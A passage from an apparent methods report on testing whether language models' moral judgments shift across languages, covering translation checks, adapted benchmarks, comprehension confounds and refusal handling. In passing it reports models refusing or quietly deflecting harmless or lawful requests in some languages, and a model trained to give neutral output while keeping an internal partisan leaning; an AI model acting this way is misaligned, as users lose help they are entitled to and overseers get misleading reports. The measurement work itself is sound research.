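A sensible start is to have several people and several translation systems translate each item independently, and to run the experiment on every version. Li and colleagues repeated their comparison with a second translator. Huang and colleagues produced four machine translations of each story in each language, two from translation services and two from language models. An automatic screen for problems such as changed names or unusual length flagged 184 translations, and the researchers read these and excluded 71. They wrote the questions separately in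 each language.

Human translators are worth the expense because machine translation can hide a gap between languages as well as create one. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) gave 25 models the same two comprehension tests in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. On one test, average accuracy was 91.2% in English, 81.2% in the human translation and 87.1% in the machine translation. The models did better on the machine version in all 23 combinations of test and language. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that machine translations stay closer to the English source. A moral question in Korean that closely follows English wording might similarly draw out the model's English answer, but the study didn't test moral questions.

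*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) links outright translation errors to a drop in accuracy of about 6 to 8 percentage points. Comparing independent translations reveals an error that one translator made, but not one that they all made. Where a language has no close equivalent for a moral term, every translation may distort its meaning in the same way.

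In back-translation, a second translator translates the questionnaire back into the original language, and the researcher compares the result with the original and corrects the differences. Behr and Hanke (2019) warn against using it as the only check. A good back-translator corrects the first translator's mistakes, hiding them from the researcher. For example, if the third label on a translated four-point health scale means "mediocre", a back-translator who knows such scales will probably write "fair". Schnohr and colleagues found that the differences in their health question went unnoticed in English back-translations.

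Behr (2017), in *Assessing the use of back translation*, examined the records of the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey and had additional people repeat the comparison between the back-translations and the original text. They did not consistently find the same flaws. Native speakers then checked the actual translations and found that back-translation had raised a number of false alarms and missed many problems. Using a language model for the back-translation probably makes this worse, since a fluent model tends to smooth over odd phrasing.

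Part of the comparison can be automated with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. Low similarity between the original and the translation is a useful warning that the translation has drifted off the subject, but this check can't confirm that the two have equal moral force. For example, the neutral and the disparaging Arabic terms for homosexuality refer to the same thing, so two sentences that differ only in that term may well get similar numbers.

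Bilingual reviewers can judge the force of a translation if the researcher asks them to. A reviewer who is asked only whether the translation is correct will approve a word that is accurate but harsh. It is better to have different people rate the harshness of each version, with each person seeing only one, because someone who has just read the English tends to read its meaning into the translation. Survey researchers often use a team procedure called TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). Reviewers still disagree. In the health survey, several of the national teams were divided about which way their own word for "fair" leaned. Bilinguals may also read a sentence differently from people who speak only one of the languages, and a model may have learned a word from texts quite different from those either group reads.

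Another control is to write half the items first in English and half first in Korean, then translate each half into the other language. If *g* is the true gap, English minus Korean, and translating an item changes its score by the same amount, *t*, whichever way it is translated, then the measured gap is *g − t* for the items that began in English and *g + t* for those that began in Korean. Suppose these gaps are 10 and 2. Then *g* is their average, 6, and *t* is −4, so translation lowers scores by 4 points, and a study that used only English originals would have reported a gap of 10 instead of 6.

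This works only if the two halves cover comparable topics, and it misses any fixed mismatch between words. If the usual Korean word for "wrong" is harsher than the English one, translators will still use each to translate the other, and the mismatch will remain in *g*. Native items are still worth the effort. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared translated tests with natively written ones in seven pairings and found that a translated test was a better substitute for a native one when the two overlapped more in content and local references.

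The last step is to repeat the analysis without the suspect items. *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026) surveyed people in two languages and found that two items behaved differently in the English form. The researchers gave those items separate parameters for each language and refitted the model, and the other estimates hardly changed. They recommend that anyone comparing the two forms do the same or use only the remaining items.

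For moral questions, though, removing every item that differs between languages could remove the cultural difference too. If obeying parents carries more weight in Korean text, an accurately translated item about obedience will be flagged just as a mistranslated one would. Bilingual reviewers should decide which flagged items are mistranslated without knowing which language scored higher, and the researcher should report the gap with and without those items.

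### MCLASH and the problem with adapting stories

All these controls assume that the story should stay the same in every language. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, argue that a faithful translation can be the wrong test. A story translated into Korean but set at Thanksgiving or in a Wendy's is still about America, and a model may apply American norms to it. They criticize several earlier studies for this reason, including the one by Farid and colleagues, who translated their stories directly.

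Lee and colleagues built MCLASH, a benchmark that adapts its stories to each culture. It starts from 345 long English dilemmas, many of them about public life. In one, off-duty firefighters in Oregon cut down trees and take the wood home, and a state ethics commission reprimands their chief. The researchers instructed the language model Qwen3-32B to rewrite the dilemmas in Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, replacing names, institutions and customs but preserving the values in conflict. They chose it over GPT-4o, which mostly translated directly. Native speakers then revised the stories using a checklist that included food, gestures, institutions and currency. Finally, the researchers translated each story back into English, mainly to catch American names that remained.

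They report no score for agreement between reviewers because, they argue, several answers can be equally good. For example, the American company Meta could become either Naver or Kakao in Korean. That is reasonable for names, but without a score, readers can't tell whether reviewers would agree that a dilemma had kept its moral weight.

Each story in MCLASH comes with descriptions of a character, and the model says whether that character would find an action acceptable, unacceptable or ambiguous. The character's stated priorities determine the correct answer, so the benchmark does not measure the model's own values. Lee and colleagues used MCLASH to test a prompting method, MET, in which the model first picks relevant considerations from a list of 37, such as care ethics or the interests of everyone affected, and then reasons from them in the user's language. On three small models, MET alone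 changed the average score (macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100) by −0.1, +0.6 and −3.8 points. When the models were also trained on their own correct reasoning, scores rose by 3.7 points on average.

The considerations that helped most differed between languages. Contractarianism, which judges an act by what everyone affected could fairly agree to, helped in Korean and Chinese, and Lee and colleagues connect this with Confucian ideas of mutual obligation. But the stories also differ between languages, so the considerations may have suited the rewritten stories more than the speakers' culture.

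One adaptation allowed by the reviewers' checklist turns a story about racism between Black and white people into one about discrimination against ethnic minorities, and changes the action under judgment to match. The new story may be more natural to its readers, but it poses a different moral problem. Moving the firefighters to South Korea would likewise bring in Korean rules on what public employees may accept. If a model then judges the chief more harshly, it may be applying the same values to different facts.

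Dropping unsuitable stories also left 264 of the 345 dilemmas in Chinese, 277 in Hindi and 330 in Malay. Averages over the full sets therefore cover different dilemmas, so a comparison of two languages should use only the dilemmas kept in both. Even this leaves out the dilemmas that were hardest to adapt, which may be the ones where cultures differ most.

A researcher who wants natural stories and a controlled comparison can cross the setting with the language. For the firefighters, this takes four versions, here with invented scores for how acceptable the model finds their conduct:

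| | Asked in English | Asked in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Set in Oregon | 70 | 66 |
| Set in South Korea | 60 | 56 |

Scores for the English original and the adapted Korean story differ by 14 points. The table shows that 4 of these come from the language and 10 from the setting. With real scores, the language might matter more in one setting than in the other, in which case the researcher would have to report the language gap for each setting separately. Both stories also need good translations, so all the earlier checks still apply.

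## Testing whether the model understands the language well enough

Even a perfect translation gives misleading results if the model misunderstands it. Language models learn mostly from English. *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) reports that, according to Meta, high-quality text in other languages made up just over 5% of Llama 3's training data and covered more than 30 languages. A model may therefore understand a language poorly even if it writes it fluently. Its misunderstandings don't necessarily cancel out over many questions, because they can push scores in a consistent direction that looks like a difference in values.

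### How misunderstanding can look like different values

In an invented example, a model rates moral statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It understands a statement with probability *c*, and otherwise answers 3, the midpoint. If *v* is its average rating when it understands, its overall average is

*x = cv + 3(1 − c)*.

Suppose that *c* is 0.95 in English and 0.6 in Hindi, and that the model has exactly the same values in both languages.

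| Rating when understood | Average in English | Average in Hindi | Change from English to Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 4.52 | 3.96 | −0.56 |
| 3.8 | 3.76 | 3.48 | −0.28 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.48 | 2.04 | +0.56 |

The size of the change is (0.95 − 0.6) × (*v* − 3), so it grows with the item's distance from the midpoint. If the first row is a statement about care and the last a statement about purity, the model seems to value care less and purity more when it answers in Hindi. A researcher who expects Hindi text to carry more traditional values would take this as confirmation, although the only cause is that the model misread 40% of the Hindi questions. The model's Hindi average for care would fall to 3.96 even if Hindi speakers rated care at 4.8 in surveys, because their beliefs don't affect the result.

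The individual answers are more informative than the average. If the model answers 5 in 60% of cases and 4 in the rest when it understands the care statement, and 3 when it doesn't, then 3s might make up 5% of its answers in English and 40% in Hindi. The standard deviation would rise from 0.59 to 0.87. A model with slightly milder values in Hindi could reach the same average with much less spread by answering 4 nearly every time. A cluster of answers at the midpoint, alongside a group that matches the English answers, therefore points to misunderstanding.

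Low noise doesn't prove good understanding, however. In this example the noise peaks when the model understands about half the questions, and a model that understands nothing answers 3 every time. A model may also misread a sentence the same way on every attempt, and then the noise appears between different wordings of the item instead of between repeated answers to the same wording.

The default doesn't have to be the midpoint. A model that agrees with whatever it doesn't understand has a default of 5, so the item at 1.4 averages 1.58 in English and 2.84 in Hindi, while the item at 4.6 rises slightly, from 4.62 to 4.76. Every score goes up, which looks like a level shift. To find the default, a researcher can plot each item's Hindi average against its English average. If competence is the only cause and is about equal for all items, the points lie on a line that has a slope of 0.6/0.95,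 or about 0.63, and crosses the diagonal at the default. A model that just uses a narrower part of the scale in Hindi produces a similar line, so the researcher should also look at the individual answers.

### The multilingual Defining Issues Test

An early study shows how hard it is to interpret such a pattern in real data. The Defining Issues Test, a psychological test from the 1970s, presents a dilemma and 12 considerations that might be relevant to it. The respondent decides what the person in the story should do and ranks the four most important considerations. The test is based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people progress from self-interest, through respect for existing norms, to "post-conventional" principles such as justice and individual rights. A post-conventional consideration scores 40 points if ranked first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if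 fourth. The total, called the P-score, ranges from 0 to 100.

Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, gave nine dilemmas to three models in six languages. They used Google's translations, which native speakers checked. For each dilemma, they used 48 orderings of the options and considerations. They dropped Arabic because two of the models ran out of space before finishing their answers, and they left Hindi out for Llama2-70B-Chat for a similar reason.

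| P-score | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | – |

Each of the three models scored lowest in either Hindi or Swahili. ChatGPT did no better in Hindi than if it had picked considerations at random. Its Hindi results include one dilemma with no score and several suspiciously round scores, such as 10.00 and 20.00, so it may have given few usable answers. Llama2-70B-Chat replied in English to prompts in Swahili and even Chinese.

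GPT-4's Hindi scores look partly like the drift in the invented example. If GPT-4 sometimes chose at random in Hindi, its highest English scores should fall most. Its scores fell by an average of about 2 points on the three dilemmas where it scored lowest in English, and by 19 on the other six. But its score on a dilemma about authorship of a scientific paper rose from 63.8 to 66.6. Nine dilemmas is also a small sample, and unusually high scores tend to fall on any second measurement.

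A model could get a low P-score because it misunderstood the language or because it absorbed a culture's respect for duty, since the score ranks respect for norms below abstract principle. The test also includes some irrelevant considerations, which don't count toward the score, to catch inattentive respondents. A model that picks these more often in Hindi than in English has probably misunderstood something, whatever its values.

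GPT-4's P-score was almost as high in Russian as in English, yet its verdicts on what the person should do differed most from those in the other languages when it answered in Russian. Poor command of Russian is therefore an unlikely explanation. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the verdicts reflect Russian values, which are far from those of English-speaking countries in the World Values Survey. But China is also close to Russia in that survey, and the verdicts in Chinese and Russian still differed significantly.

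### What newer models show

These three models are now outdated, but the ranking of languages has changed less than one might expect, at least among models that anyone can download. Farid and colleagues compared native speakers' judgments with those of several models, including some from the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. Spanish (0.63), Chinese (0.62) and Russian (0.57) scored below English but well above Arabic and Hindi. The researchers also tested a set of dilemmas they had translated from Chinese. Prompts in Chinese gave no advantage there, even though Chinese annotators had supplied the correct answers. Russian scored highest, at 0.51, with English, Chinese and Spanish close behind.

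The strongest commercial models seem to do better. Powdthavee had such models rate each scenario from 1 to 5 in languages that included Swahili, Hindi and Bengali. For the scenarios that left the institutional setting implicit, the standard deviation between languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.34, and the two lowest values came from scenarios about nepotism. If the models missed 40% of the questions in one language, the standard deviation would be higher than 0.04, unless their ratings were already near the default. A standard deviation of 0.34 could still be due to the models understanding one or more languages poorly.

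*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the more demanding skill of judging whether an answer conveys appropriate values. Its benchmark, X-Value, has 4,750 question-answer pairs about public issues in 14 languages. Native speakers labeled each answer appropriate or inappropriate, and the model has to give the same label. Ten leading models got 69 to 76% right when the prompt only defined the task, and 74 to 83% when it also included the annotators' checklist.

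With the short prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy ranged from 83.1% in Spanish to 56.7% in Chinese. With the checklist, Chinese became its best language, at 79.1%, and Spanish its second worst, at 68.3%. A checklist in the prompt doesn't teach a model Chinese, so we can't conclude from the short-prompt score that GPT-5.2 has a poor command of the language.

It is more likely that the checklist changed GPT-5.2's default from approving answers to rejecting them. With the short prompt, the model approved 92% of the appropriate answers but rejected only 58% of the inappropriate ones. With the checklist, it approved 37% of the appropriate answers and rejected 95% of the inappropriate ones. Its accuracy in a language therefore depends heavily on what share of that language's items are inappropriate.

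The items also differ between languages, because Chen and colleagues collected them separately in each one. All ten models were more accurate in Urdu than in English with the short prompt, but that doesn't mean they understand Urdu better. The selection of items may also have hidden real differences in competence. In every language, the researchers aimed to take 30 of each 50 items from those on which three language models had disagreed, so they were choosing items of similar difficulty for models. X-Value is good evidence that judging values in text is still difficult, but it can't rank languages by how well a model understands them, because that would require the same items in every language.

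### Comprehension questions for each dilemma

The most direct check is to ask the model about the facts of each story. In one dilemma from Khandelwal and colleagues, a software engineer called Timmy discovers a bug that threatens customers' privacy. Only he can fix it, but doing so would make him miss his best friend's wedding, where he has promised to officiate. A researcher could ask who else can fix the bug, what Timmy has promised and what may happen if he goes to the wedding. The questions should cover the facts on which the verdict depends, and the answer to at least one should depend on understanding a negation.

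The researcher should ask these questions in a separate conversation from the moral question, since they draw attention to particular facts and could change the verdict. The researcher should also ask them without the story. If the model still does better than chance, it can guess the answers from general knowledge, and the questions are too easy.

Correct guesses make comprehension look better than it is. With four options, a model that understands with probability *c* and otherwise guesses will get a share *a* = *c* + (1 − *c*)/4 of the questions right, so

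*c = (4a − 1)/3*.

A score of 70% in Hindi therefore gives *c* = 0.6. If the model's ratings of the care statement differed by 0.9 between English and Hindi, then under the midpoint model misunderstanding would account for 0.56 of the difference and other causes for the remaining 0.34. This correction is only rough, because it assumes that the language model always falls back on 3 when it misunderstands and that missing a fact ruins the whole judgment. A safer method is to keep only the dilemmas that the model understood in both languages, using a cut-off for understanding chosen before anyone sees the moral answers.

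Good comprehension doesn't guarantee good moral reasoning. A model may know that Timmy made a promise and that customers are at risk, yet fail to weigh one against the other. The rule-following test by Agarwal and colleagues comes closer to measuring this ability, because the model has to connect the facts to a principle. But a model that passes this test in Hindi might still reason less thoroughly when it isn't given a rule. Farid and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B's explanations were shorter in Hindi and contained fewer signs of moral language. The second finding is less certain, because it relies on a dictionary of moral words translated from English, which may miss ordinary Hindi expressions.

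### Moral items on which everyone agrees

Another check uses moral questions that should get the same answer everywhere, such as whether it is wrong to injure a stranger for fun. If the model condemns this less firmly in Hindi, the values of Hindi speakers are unlikely to be the reason. Such questions could come from the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios in an existing collection that *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* mentions, or from the "consensus" items in X-Value. Speakers of each language should confirm that they agree on the answers, because a question that seems settled to an English-speaking annotator may be open elsewhere.

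Powdthavee's control dilemmas about private life serve a related purpose, although people may well disagree about them. If a model is generally weaker in some languages, that should affect its answers to these dilemmas too, so general weakness is a less likely explanation for a larger gap between languages on the institutional dilemmas.

Control items need to be about as long and difficult as the contested ones, with scores about as extreme. In the midpoint model, a control item at 1.4 rises by 0.56 in Hindi, but a contested item at 2.6 rises by only 0.14. Subtracting the control gap from the contested gap would therefore overcorrect and could create a difference in the opposite direction. A model can condemn a one-line question about torture by recognizing a single word, which is little evidence that it can follow a long story about an inheritance. Including acts that everyone approves of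 also helps, because a model that condemns everything it fails to understand would pass a test made up only of terrible acts.

### Competence scores as a covariate

Researchers can also add competence to a regression as a covariate and see how much of the gap remains. This can't work with two languages and one competence score for each, because language and competence then change together and a regression can't separate their effects. Competence has to vary within each language, either between items or between models.

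Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, used differences between models to test whether better command of a language brings answers closer to its speakers' values. They compared three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, with three of Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each prompt, in English, Danish, Dutch or Portuguese, asked the model to imagine interviews with ten citizens about a topic such as divorce or tax evasion, without naming a country. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labeled each imagined opinion as for or against. They measured cultural alignment as the correlation, across topics, between the share of imagined citizens in favor and the share in favor in World Values Survey data.

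A mixed-effects regression gave each model its own baseline and estimated how cultural alignment changed with competence in each language. For the Gemma models, the relationship was positive in all four languages. For the OpenAI models, the coefficient was positive in English (0.11, *p* = .04), close to zero in Danish (0.009), negative in Dutch (−0.19, *p* = .004), and not significant in Portuguese (0.089). So there was no consistent link between competence and cultural alignment. In Dutch, five of the six models gave answers closer to American survey answers than to those from the Netherlands.

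Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that competence may help up to a threshold, after which other influences dominate. This would explain why the weaker Gemma models benefited more. It also fits the midpoint model, in which understanding more questions makes little difference once *c* is near 1. But with only three models per family, the results could easily depend on some other feature of those models.

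The strongest predictor of alignment was how consistently the model answered when the same topic was reworded, with a coefficient of 0.62. Part of this is arithmetic, because if a model's answers correlate only 0.5 with its own answers on a second attempt, they can't be expected to correlate much above 0.7 with anything else. Inconsistency therefore weakens every comparison with human values, whatever causes it.

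The study's competence scores also measure understanding of a moral question only loosely, because they come from general benchmarks. The English score averages tests of general knowledge, reading, school mathematics and computer programming. The Danish one includes recognizing names and explaining idioms, and the Portuguese one includes questions from the Brazilian bar exam. A model can improve at programming without getting better at reading a dilemma about abortion, and a score of 70 doesn't mean the same thing in English and Danish. MultiTP used the number of people who speak each language, which is an even looser proxy. A covariate based on comprehension questions about the study's own dilemmas avoids most of these problems.

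### Competence depends on the topic

A single competence score per language would not be enough, even if every language had the same benchmark. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) varied the language of a question separately from the culture it was about, so a question about China appeared in both Chinese and English. It asked eight models 500 questions for each combination of language and country, all about everyday facts such as the age at which children start preschool.

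On average, the models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese than in English. On questions about Indonesia, they scored 15.7 points higher in the local language. On questions about Iran, they scored about 1 point lower in Persian than in English, which the researchers attribute to models with little or no Persian in their training data. Some of the local-language advantage may come from the scoring, because the accepted answers were translated into English and a correct English answer could be marked wrong if it used different words.

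The models also tended to answer questions about the United States more accurately than questions about other countries, whatever the language. In Spanish, Llama-3-8B got 74.5% of questions about the United States right, but 58.9% of those about Spain. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was 1 percentage point.

These were factual questions, so they give no direct evidence about moral judgment, but they do show that a model isn't always most competent in English. In a dilemma about an Indonesian wedding, the model may miss something in the English version that it would have caught in Indonesian. The English version should therefore have comprehension questions too, and they should cover the local customs that the dilemma depends on.

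Some researchers reduce the problem by comparing only languages with plenty of training text, as Li and colleagues did with English and Chinese. This makes gross misunderstanding less likely, but it leaves out the languages whose speakers the models may serve worst. Researchers can keep Hindi or Swahili in the study by running several models that differ in how well they understand the dilemmas. If the gap between languages shrinks steadily as comprehension improves, poor comprehension probably caused much of it. If the best models still show the gap, and their answers to the agreed items match across languages, researchers have good reason to look for another cause.

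## Handling refusals and missing answers

A model that understands a dilemma may still not give a usable answer. Researchers often drop such cases and average the rest, which does little harm if the missing answers are few or random. On moral questions, they are often numerous and not random, so dropping them can create, hide or reverse a gap between languages.

### Refusals, evasions and invalid output

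In an outright refusal, the model states that it won't answer. In an evasive neutral reply, it discusses the question, often giving both sides, but takes no position. Invalid output is an attempted answer that the researcher can't score, such as a paragraph of advice where the prompt asked for a number.

Some refusals come from filters around the model rather than the model itself. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) attribute error messages and canned texts that recur word for word to these filters, and refusals the model words itself to its training. They asked 14 models, since replaced by newer ones, about 2,371 political figures in six languages. Only 3.3% of the responses were refusals, but the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused often in Russian, while Claude and GPT-4o refused most in Chinese. Gemini refused more than the other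 Western models when its default safety filters were on. A study should therefore use the same filter settings and means of access in every language.

Invalid output is easy to mistake for refusal. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) notes informally that many apparent refusals of its dilemmas were formatting failures. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers had to record 0.3 to 1.8% of English answers as unknown, but the rate was high in Persian for every model. The rate alone can't show whether the models avoided politics in Persian or just failed to follow the required format. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) lists other possibilities, including replies in the wrong language or without the keywords that the scoring program looks for.

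Counting only explicit refusals causes the opposite error. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese-developed models political requests, such as help with organizing a lawful petition. In Chinese, 23% of the answers were deflections, compared with 2% in English. These answers withheld help without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels. A count of explicit refusals would make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. The Chinese figure is preliminary because AI models labeled the answers and nobody had yet resolved their disagreements. In a study of moral verdicts, speakers of each language should check the automatic labels on a sample of the replies.

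### Why dropping missing answers is risky

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model whether the act in each of 100 dilemmas is permissible. In English, the model answers all 100 and calls 60 acts permissible. In Hindi, it answers 70 and calls 35 permissible. Among the dilemmas it answers, the model calls 60% of the acts permissible in English and 50% in Hindi, so it seems stricter in Hindi.

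The 30 missing verdicts could change that. The Hindi rate over all the dilemmas would be 35% if the model had condemned all 30 acts and 65% if it had permitted them all. The English rate could therefore be up to 25 points higher than the Hindi rate or up to 5 points lower, so the direction of the gap is unknown.

More generally, if a model answers a share *a* of the items and says "permissible" to a share *p* of those, its rate over all items lies between

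*ap* and *ap + (1 − a)*.

The distance between these bounds equals the share of missing answers. If the model still judged half of the acts permissible in its Hindi answers, the bounds would show the direction of the difference only when the model left fewer than 20% of the dilemmas unanswered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 Hindi samples in the 2026 forum test, so the bounds covered the whole scale.

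The bounds describe only these 100 dilemmas. They are not a confidence interval, because they don't include the uncertainty from wording and sampling. If the model refuses some items in both languages, the researcher has to compare the lowest possible rate in each language with the highest possible rate in the other.

Narrower bounds require an assumption about the missing answers, and the English verdicts can help in judging it. Suppose they divide as follows:

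| Acts called permissible | 70 dilemmas answered in Hindi | 30 dilemmas refused in Hindi | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| In Hindi | 35 | unknown, 0 to 30 | 35 to 65 |

On the 70 dilemmas the model answered in both languages, it judged 50% of the acts permissible in each, so the apparent 10-point gap came entirely from which dilemmas it refused. In English, it judged 25 of the 30 refused acts permissible. If it also permitted 25 of them in Hindi, the rates over all 100 dilemmas would be equal. That is plausible but not certain, since the model might judge those acts differently in Hindi.

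On sensitive topics, refusals are probably related to the verdicts, so dropping them can bias the results. When Liu and colleagues changed only the place named in a request, the Chinese-developed models explicitly refused 86% of the English requests about China and 24% of those about a foreign country. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B answered a survey on abortion in the role of different people. It refused for 8 to 10% of them overall, but for 75% of those whose race was listed as "Other". In some refusals, the stated reason was that the answer options stigmatized people who had had abortions. If a model refused for this reason in only one language, its average in that language would leave out the questions with the harshest options.

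Refusals are much rarer on some other subjects. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, and GPT-5.4 explicitly refused only 0.06% of them. But a weak model may refuse even harmless prompts in a language it handles badly. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a small Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

### How much refusal rates differ between languages

Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) made an early count of refusals on value questions using *CIVICS*, a dataset of 699 statements on immigration, LGBTQI rights, disability rights, social welfare and surrogacy. Native or near-native speakers collected the statements in English, French, German, Italian and Turkish from sources such as governments, news agencies and campaign groups. The researchers asked five chat models whether each statement was true, and repeated the question with English translations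 of the non-English statements. Command-R, one of the five models, then labeled each reply as a refusal or rated its agreement with the statement from 1 to 5.

Command-R labeled 351 replies as refusals, between 5 and 6% of the total. English translations of German statements drew 77 refusals, compared with 29 for the German originals. For Italian statements, the figures were 52 and 23. The topics were the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. Safety training may have made the models refuse more often in English, but Command-R may also have recognized refusals more reliably in English.

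Refusals made up about 5 to 6% of replies on every topic except surrogacy, where they made up under 2%. LGBTQI rights drew more refusals than disability rights (110 versus 64) mainly because the dataset has more statements on LGBTQI rights.

One model, Qwen1.5-32B, produced 257 of the 351 refusals. The most common phrase in its English refusals was about access to real-time information. Many of these refusals may therefore have reflected a lack of facts more than moral caution, especially since the prompt asked whether a political statement was "true".

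Language models sometimes refuse more often in another language than in English. Urman and Makhortykh (2025), in *The silence of the LLMs*, studied chatbots' answers to questions about Vladimir Putin. Google's Bard refused 90% of these questions in Russian and 19% in English, according to Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*.

Barmettler's study asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums, based on the official summaries in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the referendums in German but 54% in Romansh. Mistral Large refused 42% in Romansh. By contrast, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% and 94% of the referendums, respectively.

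Mistral voted yes on 17% of the referendums in German and on 82% of those it answered in Romansh, but the Romansh figure is based on only about 28 answers. If all the missing Romansh votes were no, its yes rate would be about 48%, as Barmettler points out. If they were all yes, it would be about 90%. Even the lower bound is far above the German rate, so the missing votes could account for much of the gap's size but not its direction.

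Mistral may simply be poor at Romansh, a low-resource language with only about 60,000 regular speakers, so these results don't show that it has different political values in that language. Barmettler also coded ambiguous replies and replies of several paragraphs as refusals, so some of the 42% may have been failed attempts to answer.

### What each remedy changes about the question

The first step is to report the number of refusals, evasions and invalid outputs for each item and language. A difference in refusal rates matters to users even if the answers agree, because speakers of one language get less help. But it doesn't show what the answers contain. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that process images as well as text. All nine framed their answers more in line with the Chinese state's position when prompted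 in Chinese, by 3 to 26 percentage points, yet the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese than in English.

Comparing only the items that the model answered in every language ensures that the averages cover the same dilemmas. However, it also limits the comparison to topics the model judges in all the languages, which may exclude the topics where its verdicts differ most. This problem arose in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which compared ten models on the European Social Survey in English. Refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral's large model to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Keeping only the questions that all ten had answered removed eight questions, most of them about controversial topics or specific institutions.

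The researcher also has to decide when a question counts as answered. Wightman and colleagues asked each question 20 times and kept it if every model had answered at least once. Claude Opus 4.7 still refused the remaining questions 11.8% of the time. A stricter rule would make the answers more representative of each question but leave fewer questions to compare.

With bounds, the researcher can still answer the original question about all the dilemmas, but less precisely. For ratings, the researcher can replace each missing answer first with the lowest point on the scale and then with the highest. If a conclusion changes with the replacement value, it depends on the missing answers. Barmettler did something similar with a separate policy questionnaire. He first gave missing answers the neutral midpoint, then repeated the analysis with four other values from 0 to 100, and the models' overall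 position still differed from that of the Swiss parliament.

Forced verdicts measure which option a model selects when the format leaves no room for explanation, whereas a user who asks for advice would normally get a fuller reply. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models tended to refuse more when the prompt didn't insist on an answer. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time when asked to judge offensiveness under the least strict wording. If a translator turns a firm instruction into a polite request, that alone may change the refusal rate.

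With some models, a researcher can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly and calculate

*P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]*.

This gives a number even when the model would almost always refuse. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for "yes" and 0.30 for "no" in English, but 0.02 and 0.01 in Hindi. The formula gives 67% in both languages, although in Hindi the model would begin its reply with something else 97% of the time. A study should therefore also report the total probability of the two answers. The measure only compares the probabilities of two words, so it may not match the view the model would express in a full reply.

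Pistilli and colleagues used this method on base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Results from a base model are better evidence about its training text than about the answers users receive.

### Neutral answers as hidden missing data

A refusal shows up as missing data, but a model can also avoid a question by giving a neutral rating, which looks like any other answer. Suppose safety training leads a model to rate a contested act 50 out of 100 in three quarters of its English replies. It gives 80 in the rest, and it always gives 80 in Arabic, where it has no such habit. The averages are 57.5 in English and 80 in Arabic, so the model seems less approving in English, even though it gives the same rating in both languages whenever it takes a position.

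Neutral answers can also hide a gap between languages. If a model's other answers average 80 in English and 40 in Arabic, but it answers 50 three quarters of the time in both, the overall averages are 57.5 and 47.5, and the 40-point gap shrinks to 10. Powdthavee suspects that explicit wording about corruption has a similar effect.

Pistilli and colleagues name three possible sources of a neutral rating: a lack of information, a refusal on safety grounds, and recognition that the answer depends on context. Only the third is a moral judgment, and telling them apart usually requires reading the full reply. Comprehension questions can help rule out misunderstanding, which also produces answers at the midpoint.

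A reply can mention an opposing view and still take a side, as in "Yes, although some people disagree." *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (2025), a study of questions about human rights, therefore measures separately whether a reply mentions an opposing view and whether it affirms the right.

A neutral answer is also weak evidence that the model has no leaning. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The trained version gave politically neutral output but still had the internal pattern that distinguishes partisan positions. The study covered one small model, and Tam only suggests that the same may be true of other values.

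Whether to count neutral replies as missing depends on the purpose of the study. They are real answers if the study is about what users are told, so they belong in the average. But if the researcher wants to know which values a language brings out, a neutral reply that the model was trained to give conceals the answer. The researcher can then recode such replies as missing and recalculate the bounds, which may be much wider than when only refusals were counted as missing.

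## Varying prompt language and stated culture independently

A model's moral answers may still differ between two languages even when the translations are good, the model understands them, and it answers nearly every question in both languages. The model may infer from a Hindi prompt that the user is Indian and tailor its advice accordingly, or the Hindi text may affect the answer regardless of who the user is. To separate these possibilities, a researcher can state the user's country in some prompts and vary the language independently.

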